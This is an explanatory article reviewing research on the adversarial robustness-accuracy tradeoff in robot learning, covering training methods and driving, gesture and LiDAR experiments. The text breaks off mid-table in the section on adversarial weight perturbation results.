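# Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning: the 2023 study by Mathias Lechner and colleagues

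## Why did Lechner and colleagues say in 2021 that adversarial training was not ready for robots?

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a neural network resist inputs altered to fool it, but it is known to make the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argued that for robots this loss of accuracy outweighs the added resistance. Mathias Lechner was then a doctoral student at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, and the paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, later asked whether five newer techniques had changed that conclusion. That study, whose final version dates from 2023, takes two of its three robot tasks from the 2021 paper and is hard to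 understand without it.

### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with much stronger random noise. They also printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier, which still got a large fraction of them wrong. So an attacker may be able to fool a robot without breaking into its camera feed.

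The attack budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Each colour value in an ordinary image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 allows a shift of about 3% of the scale, which people barely notice. Formally, an attack on a network $f$ at an image $x$ is a perturbation $\mu$ with

$$\|\mu\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\mu) \ne f(x),$$

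where $\|\mu\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size, because the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it in reasonable time as networks grow). Researchers instead run one attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

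### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average error on the training data small:

$$\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for input $x_i$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output is from it. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

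$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\mu\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\mu), y_i).$$

For each training image, the inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer step then changes the weights to reduce the network's loss on the perturbed image. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula reduces to standard training.

The inner search has to run at every training step, so it must be fast. The cheapest method in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

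$$\mu = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The method is based on the idea that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions add up. One network in the 2014 experiments misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $k$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

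$$\mu_0 = 0, \qquad \mu_j = \mu_{j-1} + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\mu_{j-1}), y)\big).$$

This is the usual cumulative form. Kurakin and colleagues write it with a freely chosen step size and clip the result after each step to keep it within the budget and the range from 0 to 255. Equation 3 of the 2023 study lacks the term $\mu_{j-1}$ in front of the step. Taken literally, the equation would make each step replace the previous one, so with a budget of 8 and four steps, the finished attack would move each pixel by only 2. This looks like a misprint, since Lechner and colleagues describe the attack as the standard one.

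### What robustness costs on ordinary images

The 2023 study illustrates the tradeoff with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Standard training easily gives a clean accuracy above 96%, while the best network trained with TRADES, an adversarial method, reached 89%.

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its objective adds a penalty to the standard loss whenever the network's answer on a perturbed image differs from its answer on the original, and a weight sets how heavily the penalty counts. With a light penalty the network had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, at a budget of about 8 colour steps. With a penalty six times as heavy it had 84.92% and 56.61%. The same architecture under standard training reached 95.29%, so the like-for-like cost was between 6.7 and 10.4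 percentage points. (TRADES also won a 2018 competition, which the 2023 study mentions in the same sentence as the 89%, but the competition used a different set of images.)

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show why some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean data, but a shift of at most $\varepsilon$ can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Real images are not striped like this, and the example does not establish how much of the loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable.

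The figures have improved since 2019. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the latter measured under a tougher set of attacks than was used for the TRADES figures above. But adversarially trained models still lose clean accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match to a standard network of the same or similar design, they lost an average of 7.59 points.

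### Where the errors fall

These figures are all error counts, which are nearly enough for judging a system that sorts photographs. A robot's camera images, however, come in sequence, and each movement changes what the robot sees next. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations*, which includes the 2021 work, Lechner (2022) contrasts this with classification datasets, where each data point is independent of the others. Lechner and colleagues therefore examined in the 2021 paper how the lost accuracy is spread over the robot's behaviour.

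The March 2021 TechTalks article *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, which includes written comments by Lechner, describes two networks that are both wrong 5% of the time. Suppose each makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds while the robot drives at half a metre per second. Both make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, so they get the same score on a standard accuracy test. If one network's errors are evenly spaced, the robot follows a wrong command for a tenth of a second every two seconds, travelling 5 centimetres each time. If the other network makes all its errors in a row, the robot follows wrong commands for five seconds and travels 2.5 metres.

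The severity of an error also matters. Lechner gave TechTalks the example of a network that mistakes a truck for a car or for a pedestrian. Each mistake counts as one misclassification, but a vehicle that reacts to a pedestrian who is not there may do something much more dangerous than one that mistakes the truck for a car.

Lechner and colleagues sort errors into three kinds, using a threshold $\eta$ above which the loss counts as an error:

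- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$ whose neighbours, within a small distance, all have losses below it. On a robot this would be one bad command in a run of good ones.
- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input, as when a controller always steers too far to the left.
- A conditional error is an average loss above $\eta$ within some region of the inputs and below $\eta$ outside it. A robot that drives well everywhere except in corridors has a conditional error.

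### Safety domains and the theorem

The 2021 paper also widens the idea of adversarial training. A robot's designer may care less about invisible pixel changes than about a rule such as "never drive forward when something is right in front". Safety-domain training, the authors' generalisation, lets the designer name any set of inputs $D_j$ together with the answer $z_j$ that the network must give throughout the set:

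$$\min_\theta \left[R(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde{x}\in D_j}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),z_j)\right].$$

The first term, $R(\theta)$, is the average loss that standard training minimises. The second is the worst loss in each safety domain, averaged over the $k$ domains and weighted by $\lambda$. Without the first term, and with each domain defined as the set of images within $\varepsilon$ of a training image, this is ordinary adversarial training.

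There are two ways to handle the maximum. A gradient search like I-FGSM is quick but can miss the worst case. Interval bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and computes an upper bound on the loss over that range. Training continues until this bound falls below a threshold $\delta$, which guarantees that the loss is below $\delta$ for every input in the domain. However, the bound may be far above the true maximum, and the method is hard to apply to large networks.

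Lechner and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 of the paper that, after such training, the expected loss inside the safety domains is no greater than the expected loss outside them. Training stops only once the worst loss inside the domains is at most $\delta$, so the average loss inside is also at most $\delta$. For inputs outside the domains, they assume that the training loss is at least $\delta$ and that a network does no better on new data than on its training data, so the average loss outside is at least $\delta$. They also assume that the domains are bounded and that their labels never contradict the training data.

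This is a fairly weak result. It depends mostly on the assumption about $\delta$, and the proof needs a stronger version of that assumption than Lechner and colleagues state, in which the loss on the ordinary training samples reaches $\delta$ without help from the safety term. The theorem also compares two regions of input for one network, whereas the practical worry is that the network does worse outside the safety domains than a standard network would have done. To draw that conclusion, Lechner and colleagues also assume that training on one input does not affect performance on distant inputs, and that retraining by itself adds no errors. Any added errors should then lie outside the safety domains but close to their borders. (The printed inequality points the other way, but only this reading fits their stated claim.) In his comments to TechTalks, Lechner called the theoretical contributions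 limited and described adversarial training as essentially a re-weighting of different parts of the data.

Still, the theory makes predictions testable on a robot. A large safety domain such as "obstacle ahead" should produce conditional errors near its edge. Ordinary adversarial training uses tiny domains scattered throughout the data, so its errors should turn up anywhere.

### The person-following robot

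The test robot had four wheels, a colour camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances by sweeping laser beams. A person switched the robot on and off with hand gestures, and when it was on, it followed that person from about one metre away. Two separate networks handled these tasks.

The gesture network sorted camera images into idle, enable and disable. Lechner and colleagues took ResNet50, a common image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and retrained only its last few layers on 1,825 images, using FGSM with budgets of 0, 1 and 2. The LiDAR network turned 541 distance readings into one of seven movement commands. They trained it on 2,705 scans, using safety-domain training with interval bounds. Level 0 is standard training. At level 1, the network must not command forward movement when three neighbouring beams measure 20 centimetres or less. At level 2, a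 single such beam is enough to rule out forward movement, and level 3 extends the rule to scans in which the other beams reach up to 4 metres instead of 3.

Lechner and colleagues then drove the robot through seven scenarios for each network. For gestures, they counted only misreadings that switched the robot on or off.

| Network and training | Clean validation accuracy | Result over seven scenarios |
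|---|---|---|
| Gesture, budget 0 (standard) | 98.4% | 2 false switches |
| Gesture, budget 1 | 92.8% | 2 false switches |
| Gesture, budget 2 | 71.9% | 18 false switches |
| LiDAR, level 0 (standard) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 passed |
| LiDAR, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 passed |
| LiDAR, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 passed |
| LiDAR, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 passed |

At a budget of 1, the gesture network lost more than five points of accuracy, but the robot behaved no worse. At a budget of 2, the robot falsely switched on or off at least once in every scenario, from direct sunlight to an operator in a surgical mask. Lechner and colleagues interpret this spread across scenarios as a sign that the errors were transient. Scattered errors were harmless for network A in the 5% example, but here a single misread gesture can turn the robot on or off. Lechner told TechTalks that the robot switched "on and off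 without any clear command". He said this was annoying at best and could cause a crash at worst.

The network with a budget of 2 did not become robust in exchange. Its accuracy on the perturbed training images was 32.5%, about the same as random guessing among three classes, possibly because Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last layers of ResNet50 and left the rest as standard training had set them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of doing adversarial training than against adversarial training in general.

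The LiDAR results fit the theory better. The level 1 network failed when it had to drive around boxes and down a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network failed there and at a gate. Both failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the safety domains, as one would expect of conditional errors. TechTalks describes the network as too defensive, avoiding harmless places such as the hallway. The accuracy figures suggest that the cause of the lost accuracy changes with the level. At level 1 the network fitted its training scans almost perfectly, at 99.7%, and lost accuracy only on new ones, while at level 3 it reached only 57.3% on the training scans themselves.

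The standard LiDAR network passed every scenario, but it was vulnerable to attack. Lechner and colleagues found a manipulated scan that made it give the command to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot. The networks at levels 1 to 3 are provably immune to that attack. But none of the seven scenarios included an attacker, so the robot trials measured how much the protection impaired normal use, not how often it would be needed. Lechner told TechTalks that the standard network had never been seen to crash the robot, which "questions the whole point" of adversarial training. He kept to that judgement in his 2022 thesis, writing that the side-effects outweigh the robustness benefits in practice.

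## Which newer techniques did the 2023 study test, and why might they have helped?

Lechner based his negative verdict on networks that he and his co-authors had trained with fairly basic methods. In April 2022 he, Alexander Amini, Daniela Rus and Thomas Henzinger posted the first version of a new study, which asked whether recent advances had made adversarial training suitable for robots after all. They revised it in January 2023, and *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* published it that March. The researchers tested larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and vision transformers.

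An adversarially trained network can lose accuracy because it cannot fit the perturbed training data, or because it fits that data well but does badly on new data (overfitting). The 2021 LiDAR networks overfitted at level 1 and fitted the training data poorly at level 3. Larger networks mainly address poor fitting, while weight decay, smoother activations and AWP mainly address overfitting.

### Larger networks

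Researchers had already noticed that large networks lose less accuracy under adversarial training than small ones. Bubeck and Sellke gave a theoretical reason in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). A network with about as many parameters as training examples can fit those examples, but its output has to change sharply between them. A network needs about $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ examples smoothly, where each example is a list of $d$ numbers.

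They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. If it is low, a small perturbation cannot do much. Their theorem gives a lower limit for any network $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits the training data closely:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, $\tau$ is how far the training error falls below $\sigma^2$, and $\gtrsim$ means the inequality holds up to constants and logarithmic factors. For example, images in the MNIST set of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so the lower limit for a network with $p = n$ is about 28 times (the square root of 784) as high as for one with $p = nd$.

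The proof is easiest to follow if the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore outputs at least one of the two labels on only a tiny fraction of inputs, at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Its chance of matching $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them matches the labels is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$. This is close to zero unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the square root in the formula.

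The theorem also requires independent training examples, weights of bounded size, noisy labels and a training error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that its conclusion may not hold if training stops before the error gets that low.

Having $nd$ parameters is necessary under these conditions but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function with about $nd$ parameters by placing a small bump at each training point. Training may not find such a function, and the function may not classify new images correctly.

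Lechner and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Bubeck and Sellke demonstrated that contemporary networks are too small for standard datasets. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had 100 million to 1 billion. But they called the discussion "highly speculative", partly because the relevant $d$ is probably not the number of pixels. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow, and Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. Their theorem also measures perturbations by Euclidean length, whereas the robot experiments limit the change to each pixel.

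Later papers have modified the theory somewhat. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough when the inputs do not satisfy isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists an extension from squared error to common classification losses. The proofs in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) cover examples that are not independent. This matters for robots because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical.

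Neither Bubeck and Sellke nor Lechner and colleagues applied the $nd$ rule to the robot datasets, but a rough calculation is easy:

- **LiDAR:** 2,705 training scans times 541 distance readings is about 1.46 million. The four networks in the 2023 study had 0.36, 1.4, 3.2 and 5.7 million parameters, so the smallest was well below the threshold, the next just under it and the other two above it.
- **Gestures:** about 1,826 training images times 196,608 colour values (256 × 256 pixels in three colours) is about 359 million. The largest vision transformer had 304 million parameters and the largest convolutional network 58 million, so all of them were below the threshold.

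The LiDAR task is therefore the better test of the rule, since its networks fall on both sides of the threshold. The gesture figure is much less certain because those networks had already learned from a large image collection and did not have to fit the gesture images from scratch, a case the theorem does not cover. The result also depends on image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for pretrained transformers, the threshold would drop to about 275 million and the largest transformer would exceed it. If the effective dimension is close to the low ImageNet estimate, even the smallest network would easily exceed the threshold.

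### Smoother activation functions

An activation function is the simple non-linear step that a network applies to the weighted sum in each of its units. The usual choice is ReLU, $\max\{0,x\}$, which has a sharp corner at zero. In one version of their driving network, Lechner and colleagues replaced it with the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), which has a similar shape but bends gradually:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

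They took the idea from Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, a small perturbation $\mu$ changes the output by about

$$\nabla f(x)^{T}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu^{T}H\mu.$$

In a two-layer network, $H$ depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function. A function with low curvature therefore keeps the second term small, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the answer. Singla and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not prove that lower curvature always increases robustness.

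Singla and colleagues' experiments do show a large effect on overfitting. They adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With ReLU, its robust accuracy was 82.46% on the training images and 49.25% on the test images. With SiLU, the figures were 56.15% and 48.91%. The gap shrank from 33 points to 7 only because the network fitted the training images less closely. Robust accuracy on the test images did not improve, and clean accuracy fell from 83.73% to 80.55%. SiLU did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, raising final robust accuracy from 18.81% to 24.29% and clean accuracy by about a point. But a ReLU network reached 25.91% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they stopped training at the best moment.

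Lechner and colleagues' summary, better robustness at roughly the same standard accuracy, does not match the CIFAR-10 results. Low curvature also seems to matter more than smoothness. Singla and colleagues got an equally small generalization gap from a non-smooth version of ReLU with a less sharp corner, while a smooth function with high curvature overfitted more than ReLU did. They also suggest that low-curvature functions may not help very wide networks.

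SiLU's benefit seems to depend on other settings too. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), SiLU improved meaningfully on ReLU on CIFAR-10 when combined with suitable weight decay and more advanced adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues tried SiLU and higher weight decay in separate driving networks, so their driving results don't show the combined effect.

### Higher weight decay

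Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual examples. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that published adversarial training methods used different amounts of weight decay, and that these differences could change the results by more than the gains credited to the methods.

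They trained the same large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with three common settings and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Higher weight decay raised robustness by nearly six points without reducing clean accuracy, a better tradeoff than SiLU offered. Pang and colleagues found that it moved the network's decision boundaries further from the images, so an attacker had to alter an image more to change its classification.

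It is unclear whether the robot experiments reproduced this setting. Lechner and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for driving and from 0 to 0.00001 for LiDAR, so even their higher values were below the lowest in the table. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas the figures above come from plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The same decay value can have different effects under the two optimisers. In a test by Pang and colleagues on a smaller network, robust accuracy was 44.04% with Adam and 48.51% with stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

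### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, attack the network's weights during training as well as its inputs. They had noticed that adversarially trained networks did better on new data, relative to their training data, when small changes to the weights barely altered the loss. AWP trains for this directly:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\mu\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\mu),y_i), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|.$$

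The perturbation $v$ changes the weights, and $\gamma$ limits its size in each layer $l$ to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights, 0.5% in the main experiments. Each image gets its own perturbation $\mu$, but all the images in a batch share the same $v$.

A training step first perturbs the images, then shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. It computes the usual update at the shifted weights, applies it, and then undoes the shift. This adds about 8% to the training time.

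On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04% and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Added to TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17% and clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.36%. Experiments in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) indicate that AWP helps mainly by suppressing overfitting, and that large weight perturbations reduce robustness because they use up the network's capacity. AWP may therefore help more in large networks. Lechner and colleagues used it only on the gesture task, where their networks were largest.

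### Vision transformers

A convolutional network examines an image with small filters that each cover only a few neighbouring pixels at a time. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to update its description of each patch with information from all the others. Lechner and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which transformers performed better than convolutional networks with partly hidden objects, with unfamiliar kinds of images and under adversarial attack.

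Such comparisons can be misleading because transformers usually differ from convolutional networks in architecture and also use newer training recipes. The final version of the robot study cites a 2021 paper on this problem, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by Bai, Mei, Yuille and Xie. They found that convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe resisted adversarial attacks about as well as transformers did. Transformers still did better on images unlike the training data, largely because of self-attention.

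In the driving experiment, Lechner and colleagues trained the transformer and the convolutional networks with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, which removes much of this problem. The models still differed in size. The transformer had 2.0 million parameters, while the two main convolutional networks had 0.44 million and 7.7 million.

### From image benchmarks to robots

Nearly all the evidence for these techniques came from photograph collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues give several reasons why it might not apply to robots. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, compared with 256 for the gesture images. ImageNet has realistic resolution, but robot datasets are usually several orders of magnitude smaller than ImageNet. Benchmarks also score each image separately, whereas a robot's mistakes affect what it sees next.

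The first two differences have opposite effects on the number of parameters needed under the law of robustness. The gesture set has about 27 times fewer training images than CIFAR-10, but each image contains 64 times as many values. By raw pixel count, the gesture task therefore needs more than twice as many parameters, and the network has far fewer examples to learn from. A technique could easily help with one of these problems and not the other.

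Lechner and colleagues did not try every technique on every task:

| Technique | Driving | Gestures | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | 0.44 to 7.7 million parameters | 24 to 58 million (convolutional) | 0.36 to 5.7 million |
| Smoother activation | SiLU | not tested | ELU |
| Higher weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | not tested | 0 to 0.00001 |
| AWP | not tested | budgets 4 and 8 | not tested |
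| Vision transformer | 2.0 million parameters | 22 to 304 million | not tested |

ELU, the exponential linear unit, is another alternative to ReLU. Lechner and colleagues used it for LiDAR because SiLU dips slightly before it rises, and their method for guaranteeing safety could not handle that dip. ELU was not a promising substitute, because Pang and colleagues had found it slightly less robust than ReLU on CIFAR-10, although they had to use much lower weight decay with it.

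The tradeoff remains even on image benchmarks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 300 million synthetic images, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling.

Bunzel's July 2026 VanillaBench comparison covers 186 adversarially trained models. The average loss of clean accuracy is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is only 4 instead of 8.

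Bunzel matched 184 models to standard networks, but for 94 of them he had to use a related design because nobody had published a standard result for the exact one. The exact matches alone still show a loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, and all the ImageNet matches are exact. The newest model dates from 2024, so the comparison does not show whether methods from the past two years have narrowed the gap.

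## Did the newer techniques close the gap on the three robot tasks?

The newer techniques narrowed the gap on all three tasks and nearly closed it in gesture recognition, where a large transformer trained with AWP was robust and almost as accurate as the best standard network. In driving, a larger network and a vision transformer performed much better under heavy adversarial training, but only in the seasons they had trained on. In LiDAR navigation, every network with a safety guarantee stayed below the accuracy that Lechner and colleagues considered acceptable.

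The first version of the study, from April 2022, has full tables of crashes and accuracies. The published version replaces the driving tables with a graph, shortens the gesture tables and adds AWP. The exact crash counts here therefore come from the first version, and everything about AWP comes from the published one.

### Driving

The driving networks had to use a small image (160 by 48 pixels) from a camera on top of a car to predict how sharply the road ahead curves. A human driver had recorded the training images on a test track in summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues let each network drive in VISTA, a simulator based on recordings of real roads. The test was closed-loop, so a network that steered badly would next see the road from a worse position.

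Lechner and colleagues trained each kind of network at every attack budget from 0 to 8, using I-FGSM to generate the attacks. Each trained network then drove 100 times in each of four conditions, and a drive counted as a crash if the car left the road. The summer and winter drives used new recordings of conditions in the training data, which included no autumn or night driving. The networks were not attacked during the drives, so the crash counts measure any harm adversarial training does to normal driving, not the protection it gives against attacks.

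With standard training, most of the networks completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. After training at high budgets, none of the networks drove safely. In winter, at a budget of 8, the baseline convolutional network crashed 51 times in 100 drives, the large convolutional network 20 times and the transformer 5 times. Size cannot be the only reason the transformer crashed least, because it had about a quarter as many parameters as the large convolutional network.

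The other changes helped less. Higher weight decay reduced crashes only at low budgets, and the networks with SiLU did worse than the baseline. The published version adds a baseline network trained with AWP, so Lechner and colleagues tested AWP on driving as well as on gestures. They plot this network's crashes but do not give the numbers or discuss them in the text. According to the caption, the large convolutional network and the transformer did best under heavy adversarial training, so AWP alone did not match either.

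In autumn, even the weakest adversarial training, with a budget of 1, a change far too small to see, raised the baseline's crashes from 1 under standard training to 30 and the transformer's from 0 to 43. The transformer was the best network in winter at a budget of 8, but in autumn it did worse than the baseline at a budget of 1. Its good winter result is therefore weak evidence of how it would drive on roads that look different from the training data. The transformer's poor autumn result is surprising because transformers had handled unfamiliar images well in earlier comparisons.

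Lechner and colleagues conclude that standard training gave the best driving across the four conditions, but night driving is weaker evidence against adversarial training because the standard networks were already bad at it. They crashed between 36 and 71 times in 100 drives, depending on the design.

Over a hundred drives, a difference as large as 51 against 20 is too big to be explained by chance variation between drives. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because Lechner and colleagues repeated every training run with five random seeds for gestures and LiDAR but mention no such repeats for driving. A second transformer trained in the same way might have crashed more or less often.

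### Why the gesture task needed new test images

The gesture task and its 2,029 images date from 2021. Lechner and colleagues used 90% of the images for training and 10% for validation. They noticed that the validation images came from the same time and place as the training images, so a network could score well on them without being able to recognise gestures anywhere else. Lechner calls this potential data leakage in his thesis.

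They therefore collected 459 new images at a different time and location as a test set. A ResNet50 adversarially trained at a budget of 2 scored 98.7% on the old validation images and 76.0% on the new ones. With standard training, the same network scored 99.5% and 93.5%. Adversarial training thus seemed to lower accuracy by less than one percentage point on the old images, but it lowered accuracy by 17.5 points on the new ones.

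The 98.7% is also far above the 71.9% that the 2021 network reached on its validation images at the same budget. None of the five newer techniques can explain this improvement, because both networks were ordinary ResNet50s. It probably happened because the researchers retrained all the layers in 2023. In 2021, Lechner and colleagues wrote that they had retrained only the last few, but in his thesis Lechner describes the same experiment as training a new output layer and then adjusting all layers for two passes through the data.

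The new procedure also made the network robust, which the old one had not done. Under attacks with a budget of 2, the 2023 network still classified 96.0% of the old validation images correctly. So a good part of the 2021 failure came from how the researchers had trained the earlier network. But the weak score on the new images shows that the accuracy problem remained.

### Larger networks and transformers on the gesture task

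Lechner and colleagues compared three convolutional networks (ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152, from smallest to largest) with three sizes of vision transformer. These are their average accuracies over five training runs, on the new test images without any attack, from the first version of the study.

| Network | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 76.0% | 68.6% | 51.8% |
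| ResNet101 | 85.9% | 82.9% | 76.1% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| ResNet152 | 87.2% | 82.1% | 75.8% | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Small | 94.1% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 75.2% | 41.1% |
| ViT-Base | 82.3% | 79.4% | 84.5% | 76.0% | 54.6% |
| ViT-Large | 85.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 71.0% | 47.2% |

Extra size did not help the convolutional networks. ResNet50 was the best of the three at a budget of 1, and all three were practically equal at a budget of 2. In the first version of the study, Lechner and colleagues call this surprising and say that it contradicts the theory that larger networks are more robust. The transformers fit the theory better, since the largest one was clearly the best at budgets of 1 and 2.

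ViT-Large even did about four points better with mild adversarial training than without it. Individual runs varied by roughly three points around their averages, so the gain could be chance, but a real improvement is plausible. The published version cites earlier work in which mild attacks during training improved the ordinary accuracy of vision transformers. With so few training images, a network this large can easily memorise irrelevant details, and small perturbations may make that harder.

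Mild adversarial training also protected against attacks stronger than those used in training. On the old validation images, ViT-Large trained at a budget of 2 was 92.3% accurate under attacks with a budget of 4 and 67.1% accurate under attacks with a budget of 8. With standard training, it scored 44.1% and 20.8%. ResNet50 with standard training scored only 8.7% and 2.3%.

The first version also reports a "double descent", in which medium-sized networks do worse than both smaller and larger ones. This is a known effect, but three sizes per family are too few to establish it, and the differences are often smaller than the variation between runs. Under standard training, for example, ResNet101 and ResNet152 are 1.3 points apart, while ResNet101 runs varied by about seven points. The published version leaves the claim out.

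### Failed training runs

The scores near 42% in the table probably come from networks that learned nothing useful. Of the 459 test images, 190 show the idle position, so a network that always predicts "idle" would score 41.4%. On the validation images, these networks score about 44%, close to the 44.6% of images in the original dataset that show the idle position.

Their behaviour under attack supports the explanation that these networks always give the same answer, since an attack cannot change the output of such a network. ResNet101 trained at a budget of 8 had a validation accuracy of 44.4% without an attack and between 43.6% and 44.1% under attacks of every strength. ResNet101 at a budget of 4, ResNet152 at 8 and ViT-Small at 8 show the same pattern. Lechner and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

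In other cases only some of the five runs seem to have failed. ResNet152 at a budget of 4 averaged 60.5% on the validation images with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, which is consistent with a mixture of failed and successful runs. The right-hand side of the table is therefore a poor guide to the tradeoff, because it partly reflects how often training failed. A different learning rate or a gradual increase in the budget might have prevented those failures.

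### What AWP added

For the published version, Lechner and colleagues trained the six gesture networks with AWP at budgets of 4 and 8. The best result came from the largest transformer at the highest budget:

| Network and training | Test accuracy, no attack | Validation accuracy under attack (budget 8) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ViT-Small, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
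| ViT-Large, budget 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
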